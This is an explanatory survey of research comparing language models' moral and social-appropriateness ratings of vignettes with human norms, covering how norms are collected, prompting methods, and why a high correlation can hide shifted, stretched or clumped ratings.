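# Agreement between language models' moral ratings and human ratings of the same vignettes

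## Moral vignettes, human ratings and the models compared with them

Psychologists who study moral judgment often ask volunteers to read moral vignettes, which are short descriptions of something a person does, and rate how right or wrong the action is. Researchers now give the same vignettes to language models and compare the models' ratings with the human ratings, one vignette at a time.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate the vignette "Person X closed the elevator door before an elderly neighbor could get in" from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The average rating was −2.36. They also gave the vignette to GPT-4o-mini, one of the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, and its average rating over ten tries was −3.47. The two ratings have the same valence, meaning that both are on the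 unethical side of the scale, but the model's is about a point harsher.

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported a correlation of .95 between average human ratings and those of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, over hundreds of items. A model that matches people only on easy cases is a poor substitute for them, so it matters where the agreement holds and where it fails. The agreement could come from a language model's initial training to predict text or from the further training that makes it an assistant. The further training could also weaken the agreement.

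### Where the human numbers come from

Norming a vignette means collecting ratings of it from a sample of people, so that experimenters know in advance how good or bad the act seems. The average rating is the vignette's human norm. Psychologists use norms mainly to choose materials. *Did he or didn't he?*, a 2025 experiment on whether false information about a person keeps its influence after a retraction, needed one clearly immoral act and several neutral ones. From a published list, the researchers took a man who has an affair with his best friend's wife (norm −3.40 on a scale from −4 to 4) and a man who cannot pronounce the items on a restaurant menu (0.06).

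The list comes from Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Impression formation stimuli*. It holds 160 statements about a "Person X". The team wrote 94 of them and adapted the rest from earlier studies. They meant 48 to be morally good, 48 bad and 64 neutral, though many of the neutral ones show skill or clumsiness, such as failing a driving test for the fourth time. Four hundred Americans recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, each rated 40 statements from −4 (very morally bad) to 4 (very morally good), so each statement's norm is based on 100 ratings. The norms range from −3.78, for pushing an amputee in front of a train, to 3.63, for turning one's home into a shelter for flood victims, and the elevator item's norm is −2.08.

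Moral foundations theory sorts moral intuitions into a few foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. In *Moral foundations vignettes*, Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues (2015) wanted vignettes that each violate only one foundation. Of the 132 they published, 116 do this. The other 16 describe conduct that is odd but not wrong, such as drinking a cup of coffee with a stirring spoon. Every vignette opens with "You see" and is 14 to 17 words long.

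The raters were members of a national online panel, aged 18 to 40, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each rated 14 to 16 vignettes, so each vignette's mean is based on only about 30 ratings. The five-point scale ran from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), so raters could not call an act good. Setting traps to kill stray cats scored 3.6, and using an old rotary phone scored 0.0. Raters also picked the main reason why the act was wrong. The team kept a vignette only if at least 60% chose the intended moral foundation and fewer than 20% chose any single other one.

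A norm's precision depends on the sample behind it. For the elevator item, the standard deviation in Mickelberg's sample (roughly, the typical distance of one person's answer from the average) was 1.64. Dividing this by the square root of the number of raters gives the standard error, or how far chance alone tends to move the average. This is 0.16 for 100 raters and would have been 0.30 for 30. The gap between the 2022 norm of −2.08 and the −2.36 that Schröder's volunteers gave could be due to chance, but the model's −3.47 is much too far from the norm for chance to explain.

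Norms can differ between studies for reasons other than chance. Both sets include a soccer player who pretends that an opponent has seriously fouled him. Clifford's raters gave this 2.5 out of 4 for wrongness, and Mickelberg's gave it −1.43. The samples, scales and surrounding items all differ, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the gap, but it is about as wide as the gap between people and GPT-4o-mini on the elevator door vignette. Comparing a model with "the human rating" therefore always means comparing it with one sample's answer to one form of the question.

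Dillion and colleagues pooled these two sets with items from three other papers: Cook and Kuhn's on the off-duty conduct of employees, Effron's on whether misdeeds seem less bad after repeated encounters, and one by Grizzard and colleagues on how audiences judge characters. They converted all the ratings to a scale from −4 to 4, so a Clifford vignette with a wrongness of 3.4 became −3.4. Later teams have reused the pool. Schröder and colleagues drew 30 items from it, and Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, used all 464 scenarios to check their own method. Several results in this literature therefore rest on the same sentences and are less independent than they look. The sentences and many of their norms have also been in print for years, so a model's training data may be contaminated with the test items or even the published ratings.

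### Base models and tuned models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Schröder and colleagues compare choosing the next token to rolling a die with an enormous number of sides, on which more probable words occupy more sides. The program adds the result to the text and rolls again. Pretraining sets the probabilities by having the model predict a very large body of existing text, which produces a base model.

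A base model is trained only to continue text. Given a vignette and the question "How wrong is this?", it might continue with a number, a second question, or the rest of an imaginary survey form.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train it on requests paired with suitable replies. In learning from human preferences, people compare or grade replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The result is a tuned model, the kind that all the familiar chat products run on. Graders may reward moral views along with helpfulness and good manners, so a tuned model's harsh rating of the elevator incident could reflect the text it learned from, the graders' preferences, or both.

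Comparing a base model with its tuned version would help to separate these, but for practical reasons many studies include only tuned models. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which is about whether to report crimes by people of varying closeness to the decision-maker, covers only post-trained versions of the open OLMo models, on the grounds that reliable evaluation requires consistent instruction-following.

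### Getting a rating out of a model

The simplest way to get a rating from a model is to describe the scale, present the vignette and read the number in the reply. Cho and colleagues gave each model ten sentences at a time to rate from −10 (morally wrong) to 10 (morally virtuous), and repeated this 100 times with a new random draw of ten. They always took the most probable token, so any variation in a sentence's rating came from the sentences around it. The human rating for each sentence was the average from 41 raters.

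If the program instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Schröder and colleagues therefore ran each query ten times and averaged the results. Some researchers treat each run as a separate simulated participant, but Dillion and colleagues advise against this because they think any given model can serve as only one participant.

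A few-shot prompt puts some rated examples before the item to be rated. Dillion and colleagues used 16 of Mickelberg's statements as examples and tested GPT-3.5 on the other 464 scenarios. The examples set the answer format and show how people use the scale. For instance, the scenario with the amputee and the train is rated −3.78, and never having learned to ride a bicycle is rated −0.01. This small amount of human data contributes to the agreement between the model's ratings and people's. Few-shot prompts are especially useful with base models, because the natural continuation of a list of rated acts is another rating.

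Researchers can also read the probability of each answer directly, without sampling, if the reply must begin with one of a few permitted answers. On a rating scale, the model's rating is then the average of the options, weighted by their probabilities. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, presented pairs of Clifford's vignettes, asked which act was morally worse, and read the first-token probabilities. They acknowledge that treating the probability of a first token as the model's preference is an assumption, and that this token comes before any written-out reasoning, which can lead to a different answer.

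Wasson and colleagues' results also show that averages can mislead. They tested whether each model's choices fit a consistent ranking of moral violations from worst to least bad. Averaged over twelve sets of vignettes, the choices of four of the five models did. For three of those four, however, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

### Correlation and distance

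Suppose there are $n$ items. Let $h_i$ be the human norm of item $i$ and $m_i$ the model's rating of it, with $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ for the averages over all items. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

The numerator is large when items that people rate above their own average also get above-average ratings from the model. Dividing by the denominator puts the result between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the paired ratings fall exactly on a rising straight line of any slope, so it is possible even when the model's ratings are twice as extreme as people's.

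The mean absolute difference is the average distance between the paired ratings:

$$\text{mean absolute difference} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |h_i - m_i|$$

The mean absolute difference is measured in points on the rating scale, so a difference of one point is larger relative to a scale from −4 to 4 than to one from −10 to 10. Some papers call it mean absolute error, a term that implies the human average is the correct answer. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* reports it alongside the Pearson correlation and the Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation calculated on ranks.

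Four of the items that Schröder and colleagues used show how the two measures come apart.

| Behavior | People | GPT-4o-mini | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbor | −2.36 | −3.47 | 1.11 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers | −2.24 | −3.80 | 1.56 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | 2.56 | 3.70 | 1.14 |
| Trying to find the owner of an expensive briefcase | 3.36 | 3.64 | 0.28 |

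For these four items, $r$ is .99 and the mean absolute difference is 1.02 points. The model's ratings are farther from zero than the human ratings on both the positive and negative sides, which barely lowers the correlation but adds about a point to the mean absolute difference. Four items are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for 464.

### What "agreement" can mean

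The table measures item-level agreement, which is how closely the model's ratings follow human norms across individual vignettes. Researchers also use "agreement" to mean that a model reproduces an experimental effect, which is a difference between conditions. In the effect Effron's paper studies, a misdeed seems less unethical to people who have encountered it repeatedly. A model could match the human norm for every misdeed on Effron's list without showing this effect, or show an effect of the right size even though its initial ratings were much too harsh.

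Cho and colleagues had people and models rate the same sentences for morality and for grammar. The moral ratings of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, correlated at .97 with people's. People's moral and grammar ratings were almost uncorrelated (r = .05), while the model's correlated at .46. The model gave a well-formed sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar, and one about spending retirement savings on clean water projects 9.29. Moral content therefore affected the model's grammar ratings in a way that it did not affect people's, which comparing the moral ratings alone would not have revealed.

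Agreement can also concern the spread of answers. The response distribution of an item is the share of people, or of the model's probability, that falls on each possible answer, and the norm is only its average. On the elevator item, the standard deviation was 1.78 among Schröder's volunteers and 0.19 across the ten runs of GPT-4o-mini. The first figure measures disagreement among people and the second measures the variation of a single program, so anyone who treats runs as simulated participants is substituting the program's variation for human disagreement. Dillion and colleagues warn that models approximate average judgments better than they capture variation.

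Two items from Mickelberg and colleagues have almost the same mean rating. Cleaning a bookshelf and picking up what had fallen on the floor averages 1.00, with a standard deviation of 1.21. Forgiving a partner after two years of cheating averages 1.02, with a standard deviation of 1.95. A model that rated both exactly 1 would match the means almost perfectly, but its answers wouldn't show that people disagree far more about the forgiveness.

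## Studies that correlate model ratings with average human ratings

Dillion and colleagues obtained their correlation of .95 with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. They had at first doubted that language models could capture human judgments. Their article led to a dispute over whether models can replace human participants. Later teams have tested many newer models, mostly on other items.

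### The correlation of .95

The few-shot prompt contained an instruction explaining the scale, the rated examples, and a new act with its rating left blank. Cho and colleagues, who used the same scenarios, give an instruction that begins "For each action below, I will rate". The first person makes sense because the model then only has to continue a list that one rater seems to have started.

The acts in the scenarios range from shouting at a waiter or taking somebody else's parking spot to rescuing a person from an oncoming car. A correlation of .95 means that a linear fit to the average human ratings accounts for about 90% of the variation in the model's ratings (.95 squared is .90). Dillion and colleagues contrast this correlation with the .79 that Schramowski and colleagues reported for an older model in 2022. The .79 was based on ratings with only two values, immoral or not, which put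 lying and murder in the same category.

GPT-3.5 also outperformed Delphi, a language model that other researchers had built to make moral judgments. The article gives no figure for Delphi. The result suggests that a general model can match human ratings without specialized moral training like Delphi's, but it doesn't show how much such training helps, because the two models differ in size and many other ways.

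In Mickelberg's data, the correlation also stayed above .93 in every gender and age group. One set of model ratings can match all of these groups this closely only if the groups' average ratings are similar, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 could reproduce the views of a group that disagreed with the rest.

### What the leakage check can exclude

Dillion and colleagues checked for contamination, which they call leakage, by giving the model the beginning of a scenario and asking it to write the rest. Its endings differed from the published ones, so they concluded that it had not simply memorized the scenarios.

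The check makes it unlikely that the model had memorized the scenarios word for word and could complete them from their opening words. It can't rule out weaker forms of contamination. Models often can't recite a text that appeared only a few times in their training data, but the text may still influence their answers. The check also covered only the wording of the scenarios, not their ratings. A model could have learned from a published table that setting traps for stray cats is rated near the bottom of the scale without being able to complete the sentence about it.

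A sharper test would compare the correlations for vignettes published at different times. Clifford's vignettes appeared in 2015, while Mickelberg's and Effron's articles appeared in 2022, the year OpenAI released text-davinci-003. If memorized ratings explained much of the agreement, the correlation should be higher for the older set than for the newer ones. The test would have to account for the missing positive half of Clifford's scale, since a narrower range of ratings tends to lower a correlation. The article marks the five sources separately in its plot but reports a single correlation for all five.

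### Why moral items may be easy, and two that were not

The four authors call their finding "just one anecdote" and say they make no strong claims about how far models judge as people do. They also suggest why morality might be an unusually favorable case. People's moral judgments depend heavily on a few features of a scenario: whether someone acts intentionally, whether damage results, and whether the victim is vulnerable. Short vignettes usually state these features outright, and a language model may detect them easily. If they are right, a high correlation on moral vignettes would be weak evidence that models match people on judgments that depend on less visible features.

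Dillion and colleagues name two kinds of scenario on which GPT-3.5 and people disagreed. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5 also rated the killing of enemies in war more harshly than people did. They think competing intuitions may explain both disagreements. In the first, loyalty to one's team conflicts with good sportsmanship, and in the second, the harm of killing conflicts with the duty to protect one's comrades and country.

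One rating was too lenient and the other too harsh, so a general tendency to severity can't explain both errors. The model may have rated each act without considering its setting, since cheering for somebody is friendly on its own and killing somebody is terrible. This is a guess based on two examples that the team picked after seeing the results, but it is worth keeping in mind because a few such errors among 464 items barely lower the correlation. Schröder and colleagues later repeated the comparison on 30 of the scenarios, with wording changes that altered what the act was.

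### Good deeds in bad grammar

Dillion's team used only well-formed sentences, which leaves open the possibility that a model responds to some general signal of goodness or badness, or to how strange a sentence looks, and still produces ratings that resemble moral judgments. Cho and colleagues wrote their sentences to separate these possibilities. They began with seven good actions, seven bad ones and three neutral ones, such as taking the elevator instead of the stairs. They then wrote four versions of each of the 17 actions, from flawless to badly garbled, for a total of 68 sentences.

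One of the 17 is "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life." Its most garbled version reads "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." People rated the original 8.88 for grammar and the garbled version −7.00, on a scale from −10 to 10. Their moral ratings were 9.05 and 8.66. Garbling usually made little difference to the moral ratings, but in at least one case it seems to have changed the meaning. The sentence about testifying against corruption despite threats to one's family became "I testify corruptions despite threating my family since yesterday", in which the speaker seems to be making the threats, and its moral rating fell from 5.35 to 2.09.

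The team tested 34 chat models, ranging from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The moral ratings of 33 models correlated with the human moral ratings at .97 to .99, and those of Google's small Gemma 2 9B correlated at .91. The models' moral ratings barely correlated with the human grammar ratings (.04 to .09), similar to the .05 correlation between people's moral and grammar ratings.

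Some of that second result follows from the first. Write $r_{mh}$ for the correlation between a model's moral ratings and people's, and $r_{hg}$ for the correlation between people's moral and grammar ratings. The correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's grammar ratings must then lie in the range

$$r_{mh}\,r_{hg} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{mh}^2)(1-r_{hg}^2)}$$

With $r_{mh} = .98$ and $r_{hg} = .05$, the correlation between the models' moral ratings and grammar could be anywhere from about −.15 to .25. Bad grammar could therefore still have modestly influenced the moral ratings, but the models' ratings followed the deed described, and grammar had almost no effect on them.

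The team collected new human ratings for this study long after OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5, so the model can't have reached its .97 correlation by learning those ratings from a published table.

The 68 sentences include extreme acts, such as organ donation and mass murder, and very little in between. Rating every sentence that the team labels moral as 1, the neutral ones as 0 and the immoral ones as −1 would produce a correlation of .97 with the human averages, calculated from the published norms. GPT-3.5 did about as well as this three-way sort, GPT-5.4 reached .99, and Gemma 2 9B did worse. The human raters also agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was .82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study therefore gives strong evidence that current chat models can tell good deeds from bad ones in garbled text, but little evidence about whether they can make finer distinctions.

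Text embeddings did much worse. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, used mainly to find texts with similar meanings. An embedding model can't answer questions, so Cho and colleagues built a moral scale by subtracting the embeddings of phrases such as "ethically depraved" from those of phrases such as "morally upstanding". They then measured how closely each sentence's embedding pointed in the resulting direction. The scores correlated with human moral ratings at .82 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and .53 for Google's embedding-001.

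A grammar scale built in the same way from OpenAI's embeddings correlated at .68 with people's moral ratings but at only .14 with their grammar ratings. So not all numerical representations of text match human ratings as well as chat models do. Part of the gap may come from the method, since the chat models received an explicit question and a scale, while the embedding scale was defined by a handful of phrases.

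### Value entanglement

People distinguish between kinds of goodness, such as those of a good deed, a well-formed sentence and an expensive watch. Cho and colleagues use "value entanglement" for a model's failure to do this, in which its ratings on one scale depend on another kind of value more than people's ratings do. The failure mostly affects nonmoral ratings, which moral content distorts. The models' moral ratings stay close to the human ones.

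GPT-3.5's grammar ratings correlated at .70 with people's grammar ratings but also at .56 with their moral ratings. The grammar ratings of the strongest closed models no longer correlate much with people's moral ratings. The two correlations are .96 and .07 for GPT-5.4, and .98 and .06 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The team found the same thing with economic value. They placed objects of known price in the background of the 17 actions and had the models rate what each object was worth. In one version, for example, the kidney donor notices a Casio digital watch on the nurse's wrist, and in another a Patek Philippe. The price ratings of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, correlated at .89 with its own moral ratings and at .15 with actual prices (on a logarithmic scale). When the prompt defined economic value and told the model to disregard moral associations, the correlation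 with its moral ratings fell to .01, so OLMo could evidently separate the two kinds of value when told to.

Adding rated examples to the prompt made the entanglement worse in ten of the eleven models with entangled grammar ratings, and in Qwen2.5 7B it rose from .48 to .72. Having the models reason step by step first reduced it to .16 or less in all eleven. Dillion's prompt also used rated examples, but only for moral ratings.

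A model's moral ratings could reflect how improbable a sentence is, since immoral acts may be rarer in text than good ones. The team checked this using perplexity, the standard measure of how improbable a sentence is to a model. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity correlated at −.59 with grammar ratings but only −.15 with moral ratings, so rarity explains little of the moral ratings.

Pleasantness is harder to rule out as an explanation for the agreement with human ratings. The team had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, rate how pleasant and how moral each of the original sentences was, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 1.00. Pleasantness ratings would thus have matched the human moral norms about as well as moral ratings do. However, the team could show that pleasantness is not the main cause of entanglement. For morally neutral events, from the first warm day after winter to a rotting rat behind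 a cupboard, grammar ratings correlated with pleasantness at .18 on average, whereas they correlated with morality at .37 in the original set.

They also wrote new sentences in which pleasantness and morality differ more often, such as one about a stallholder who sells out by noon and keeps an old man's overpayment. They used these only to test for entanglement and collected no human ratings for them. With human ratings, these sentences would be a harder test of agreement than the original 68.

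In a final experiment, the team averaged Qwen2.5 7B's internal activations for 48 sentences about very good acts, subtracted the average for 48 sentences about very bad acts, and treated the difference as the model's moral direction. They then reversed that component of the activations while the model was rating. The correlation between the model's moral ratings and human norms fell from .92 to .68. The team doesn't report which items the .92 is for, but Dillion's 464 scenarios are more likely than the 68 sentences, on which the model scored .97. The same intervention raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and actual prices from .20 to .55. The model's agreement with human moral ratings therefore depends partly on an internal signal that also interferes with other judgments.

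### Other correlations from 2025 and 2026

Models also agree this closely with average human ratings on judgments that involve no obvious victim. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. American volunteers rated how appropriate each was from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings per scenario. The prompt told the models to estimate the average rating that Americans would give, which was a different task from that of the volunteers and of the models in Dillion's study. The team ran each query five times and averaged the answers. The paper reports $R^2$, the square of the correlation. Its values of .89 for GPT-4.5, .91 for GPT-5 and .82 for Claude Sonnet 4 correspond to correlations of .94, .95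 and .91.

Many of these scenarios have no damage and no vulnerable victim, so the features Dillion's team proposed can't be the only reason for high agreement. The scenarios have other features that make them easy to rate. For example, fighting is inappropriate almost anywhere, and drinking water is fine in most places.

Correlations were lower for single words. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, including morality. The models' average correlations with human norms were between .48 and .67. These averages also include scales such as concreteness and smell, and the paper gives no separate figure for morality, so they don't show that moral ratings of words correlate this weakly. Morality did stand out among the scales because the models differed considerably in how high or low they rated words overall. Shifting all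 of a model's ratings by the same amount doesn't change their correlation with human ratings, but it can move them further from the human values.

Kriegmair and Wulff also found that averaging five randomly sampled answers predicted human ratings better than taking the most probable answer, by about .03 in $r$, for every model and scale. The sampling method alone can therefore account for small differences between studies.

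*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* tests how well models predict whether people would report a wrongdoer, rather than how they rate the morality of doing so. The rank correlations between the models' predictions and human decisions were above .90, but the Pearson correlations were only above .74. The models put the scenarios in nearly the same order as people did but misjudged the distances between them. The human benchmark was also uncertain, since the annotators agreed unanimously in only 61% of cases.

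| Study | Model | Tuned or base | Items | Prompt | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dillion and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | Tuned | 464 moral scenarios | Rated examples | .95 |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Tuned | 68 sentences about 17 actions | Scale only | .97 |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Tuned | Same 68 | Scale only | .99 |
| Cho and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Tuned | Same 68 | Scale only | .98 |
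| Cho and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tuned | Same 68 | Scale only | .98 |
| Cho and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Tuned | Same 68 | Scale only | .91 |
| Cho and colleagues | text-embedding-3-large | Embedding model | Same 68 | None | .82 |
| Cho and colleagues | Gemini embedding-001 | Embedding model | Same 68 | None | .53 |
| Strimling and colleagues | GPT-4.5 | Tuned | 555 scenarios, social appropriateness | Estimate the US average | .94 |
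| Strimling and colleagues | GPT-5 | Tuned | Same 555 | Estimate the US average | .95 |
| Strimling and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Tuned | Same 555 | Estimate the US average | .91 |
| Kriegmair and Wulff | Ten open models | Tuned | Single words, 14 scales | Scale only | .48 to .67 (averages) |

Differences between the studies' correlations are weak evidence about which model is better, because the items, scales and questions change from one study to the next, and a set with many extreme items makes a high correlation easier to reach. Every chat model in the table was also tuned, so these correlations can't show how much of the agreement was already present after pretraining. Cho and colleagues did examine base versions of three models and found entanglement there too, but only in the internal activations, not in ratings.

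Correlation with the human averages and distance from them can rank the same models differently within one study. In Strimling and colleagues' study, GPT-5's estimates had a higher correlation with the human averages than GPT-4.5's but were further from them, with a mean absolute difference of 0.81 points against 0.68. GPT-4.5 would therefore have been the better choice for estimating the ratings themselves, though GPT-5 might be preferable for predicting which of two acts people consider worse.

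The title of Strimling and colleagues' paper refers to a comparison with individual people, in which GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average than the ratings of any of the 555 volunteers. Even after rounding to whole numbers, the estimates were closer than the ratings of 553 of them. But the volunteers were giving their own opinions, so an honest minority view counted as an error. Strimling and colleagues reply that a judgment of appropriateness is largely an estimate of a shared norm. That is plausible for belching in an elevator, but less plausible for moral questions on which people know that others disagree with them. The fairer test, which the team proposes, would have people estimate the average as well.

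The models' largest errors resemble the two that Dillion's team named. In the following two examples, the setting changes the meaning of the act. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, against a human average of 6.43, perhaps because people think of hymn books and scripture. It rated mumbling at the movies at 1.27, against a human average of 4.00, although mumbling may be the most considerate way to talk in a cinema.

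Some errors were specific to one model. For example, GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 4.70 points too low, while Claude Sonnet 4 was almost exactly right. But across the 555 scenarios, the signed errors of any two models correlated at between .29 and .60. Averaging the answers of several models would therefore remove less error than averaging the same number of judges whose errors were independent.

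## What a high correlation shows and what it leaves out

A high Pearson correlation shows that a model's ratings rise and fall with people's. The correlation can be high even if the model's ratings differ from the human norm on every item, or if the model can't distinguish a bad act from a slightly worse one. Both possibilities follow from the formula for $r$, and both occur in published ratings.

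### Shifted and stretched ratings

Suppose someone multiplies all of a model's ratings by a positive number $b$ and then adds a constant $a$, so that each new rating is $m'_i = a + b\,m_i$. The average changes in the same way, and the distance of each rating from the average becomes

$$m'_i - \bar m' = (a + b\,m_i) - (a + b\,\bar m) = b\,(m_i - \bar m)$$

The constant $a$ has dropped out. The factor $b$ appears once in the numerator of $r$ and once in the denominator, so it cancels and $r$ does not change.

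A model whose rating was always half the human norm plus 2 would have a correlation of 1 with the human ratings. Yet it would rate pushing an amputee in front of a train 0.11, or roughly neutral, while Mickelberg's volunteers rated it −3.78. It would rate closing the elevator door on a neighbor 0.96, or mildly good. None of its ratings would be negative, because even a norm of −4 becomes 0. Halving another model's ratings and adding 2 would likewise leave a correlation of .95 unchanged.

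The average squared difference between the two sets of ratings splits into three parts, which makes it clear how little of the error $r$ covers. With $s_h$ and $s_m$ for the standard deviations of the human and model ratings across items,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - h_i)^2 = (\bar m - \bar h)^2 + (s_m - s_h)^2 + 2\,s_m s_h\,(1 - r)$$

The first term is the error from being too lenient or too severe overall, and the second is the error from using too much or too little of the scale. Only the third depends on $r$, so a correlation close to 1 makes it small but doesn't limit the other two.

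Matthew Grizzard's team looked for such errors in ChatGPT. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarizes the team's paper in *Scientific Reports*. In the study, 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and the team compared their average ratings with predictions from text-davinci-003 (the model in Dillion's study) and the newer GPT-4o. The predictions correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. ChatGPT tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

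The count of 52 shows that the errors were widespread but doesn't measure their size. With a sample of 940, even a fairly small gap can be too big for chance to explain.

The team also counted distinct scores. One model used nine for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Part of this difference comes from averaging, because the average of many people's ratings can fall almost anywhere between two whole numbers, while a single rater who answers in whole numbers from −4 to 4 has only nine scores available. Still, if 60 situations share nine scores, at least seven must have the same score, and the model's ratings contain no information about how people would order those seven.

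A model's ratings can clump at a few values even when it is free to use decimals. Strimling and colleagues asked for estimates with up to two decimals, but Claude Sonnet 4's estimates of social appropriateness still clumped at values such as 2.35, 4.25 and 7.85. Of the four models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest correlation with the human averages.

### Thirteen vignettes, sorted by valence

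Schröder and colleagues published the average human and GPT-4o-mini ratings for each of their 30 vignettes. The table gives the first 13 from their list in the original wording, sorted by human rating. People put six of them on the unethical side of the scale and seven on the ethical side.

| Behavior | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping one's wife from leaving home or seeing others | −3.00 | −3.98 |
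| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Executing surrendering enemy troops | −2.49 | −4.00 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbor | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Breaking a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | −2.30 | −3.94 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers | −2.24 | −3.80 |
| Declining a well-paid job at a weapons maker on principle | 2.40 | 3.86 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | 2.56 | 3.70 |
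| Giving one's coat to someone in the cold | 3.09 | 3.04 |
| Driving an hour out of one's way to take a friend to work | 3.14 | 3.78 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair across a busy intersection | 3.32 | 3.76 |
| Trying to find the owner of an expensive briefcase | 3.36 | 3.64 |
| Housing five nieces and nephews for a year | 3.40 | 3.89 |

Over all 13 items, $r$ is .99. Within the six immoral items it is .41, and within the seven moral ones it is −.09.

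These figures are compatible because the numerator of $r$ is a sum of two parts. Let $g$ stand for a group of items (moral or immoral), $n_g$ for the number of items in it, and $\bar h_g$ and $\bar m_g$ for its average human and model ratings. Then

$$\sum_{i}(h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m) = \sum_{g} n_g(\bar h_g - \bar h)(\bar m_g - \bar m) + \sum_{g}\sum_{i \in g}(h_i - \bar h_g)(m_i - \bar m_g)$$

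For the 13 items, the first part, which depends only on the group averages, is 135.82. The second, which depends on how the ratings vary within each group, is 0.07. The difference between good and bad acts therefore accounts for 99.95% of the covariation, with the rest coming from differences within each group.

A rater who could only tell good from bad, and always answered 4 or −4, would reach a correlation of .993 on these items, slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini's .991.

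The average squared difference is 1.144. Stretching accounts for 0.892 of that (78%), the imperfect correlation for 0.185 and the overall shift for 0.067. GPT-4o-mini gave a more extreme rating than people did to every act except the gift of the coat, and its ratings differed from nine of the 13 norms by more than half a point.

The model's ten ratings of the coat item have a standard deviation of 2.47, against 0.20 or less on the other 12 items. Nine ratings of about 3.8 and one of −4 would produce this average and spread, so the model may have rated the gift as immoral once. Replacing the item's average with 3.82 changes the correlation within the moral group only from −.09 to −.10, so this one answer doesn't explain the lack of agreement there.

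Thirteen items are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but far too few to support a finding. With six items, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .41 runs from about −.60 to .92. Across all 30 items, the correlation is .99. It is .56 within the 14 immoral items (95% interval .05 to .84) and −.09 within the 16 moral ones (−.56 to .42), and both of these intervals are still wide.

The norms within each group also vary little, which tends to lower the correlation. The seven moral items lie within 1.00 point of one another, and the six immoral ones within 0.76. A model could do well at ranking acts that range from bad manners to murder and still fail to order six acts that people rate almost alike. A better test needs many items at every level of severity. Clifford's vignettes come closer to this, because they range from using a rotary phone to trapping stray cats and include no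 good deeds.

Ratings of everyday norms are also less likely to fall into two clusters. In Strimling's data, the average human ratings on a scale from 0 to 9 were 4.57 for kissing at the movies, 5.15 for running in one's own room and 5.39 for drinking water at a job interview. When many scenarios fall in the middle, sorting them into appropriate and inappropriate would capture less of the variation. GPT-4.5's correlation of .94 is therefore better evidence that it makes fine distinctions than a similar correlation on vignettes about kidney donors and murderers would be. However, these distinctions are more about manners than morality.

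### How the number of raters affects the correlation

Human norms contain error as well, because another sample of people would have produced slightly different averages. Suppose that each norm is the sum of a true average $t_i$, the one that an unlimited number of raters would give, and a chance error $e_i$. The reliability $R$ of the norms is the share of their variance that comes from the true averages. If the errors have nothing to do with the model's ratings, then

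$$r_{mh} = r_{mt}\,\sqrt{R}$$

where $r_{mh}$ is the model's correlation with the observed norms and $r_{mt}$ is its correlation with the true averages. Since $r_{mt}$ can't exceed 1, the square root of the reliability is the highest correlation that any model can be expected to reach. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who collect ratings of words, gives the example of a reliability of .8, for which the ceiling is .89.

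Adding raters raises the ceiling because their individual errors partly cancel. If the ratings of two people typically correlate at $c$, the reliability of an average over $k$ people is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,c}{1 + (k-1)\,c}$$

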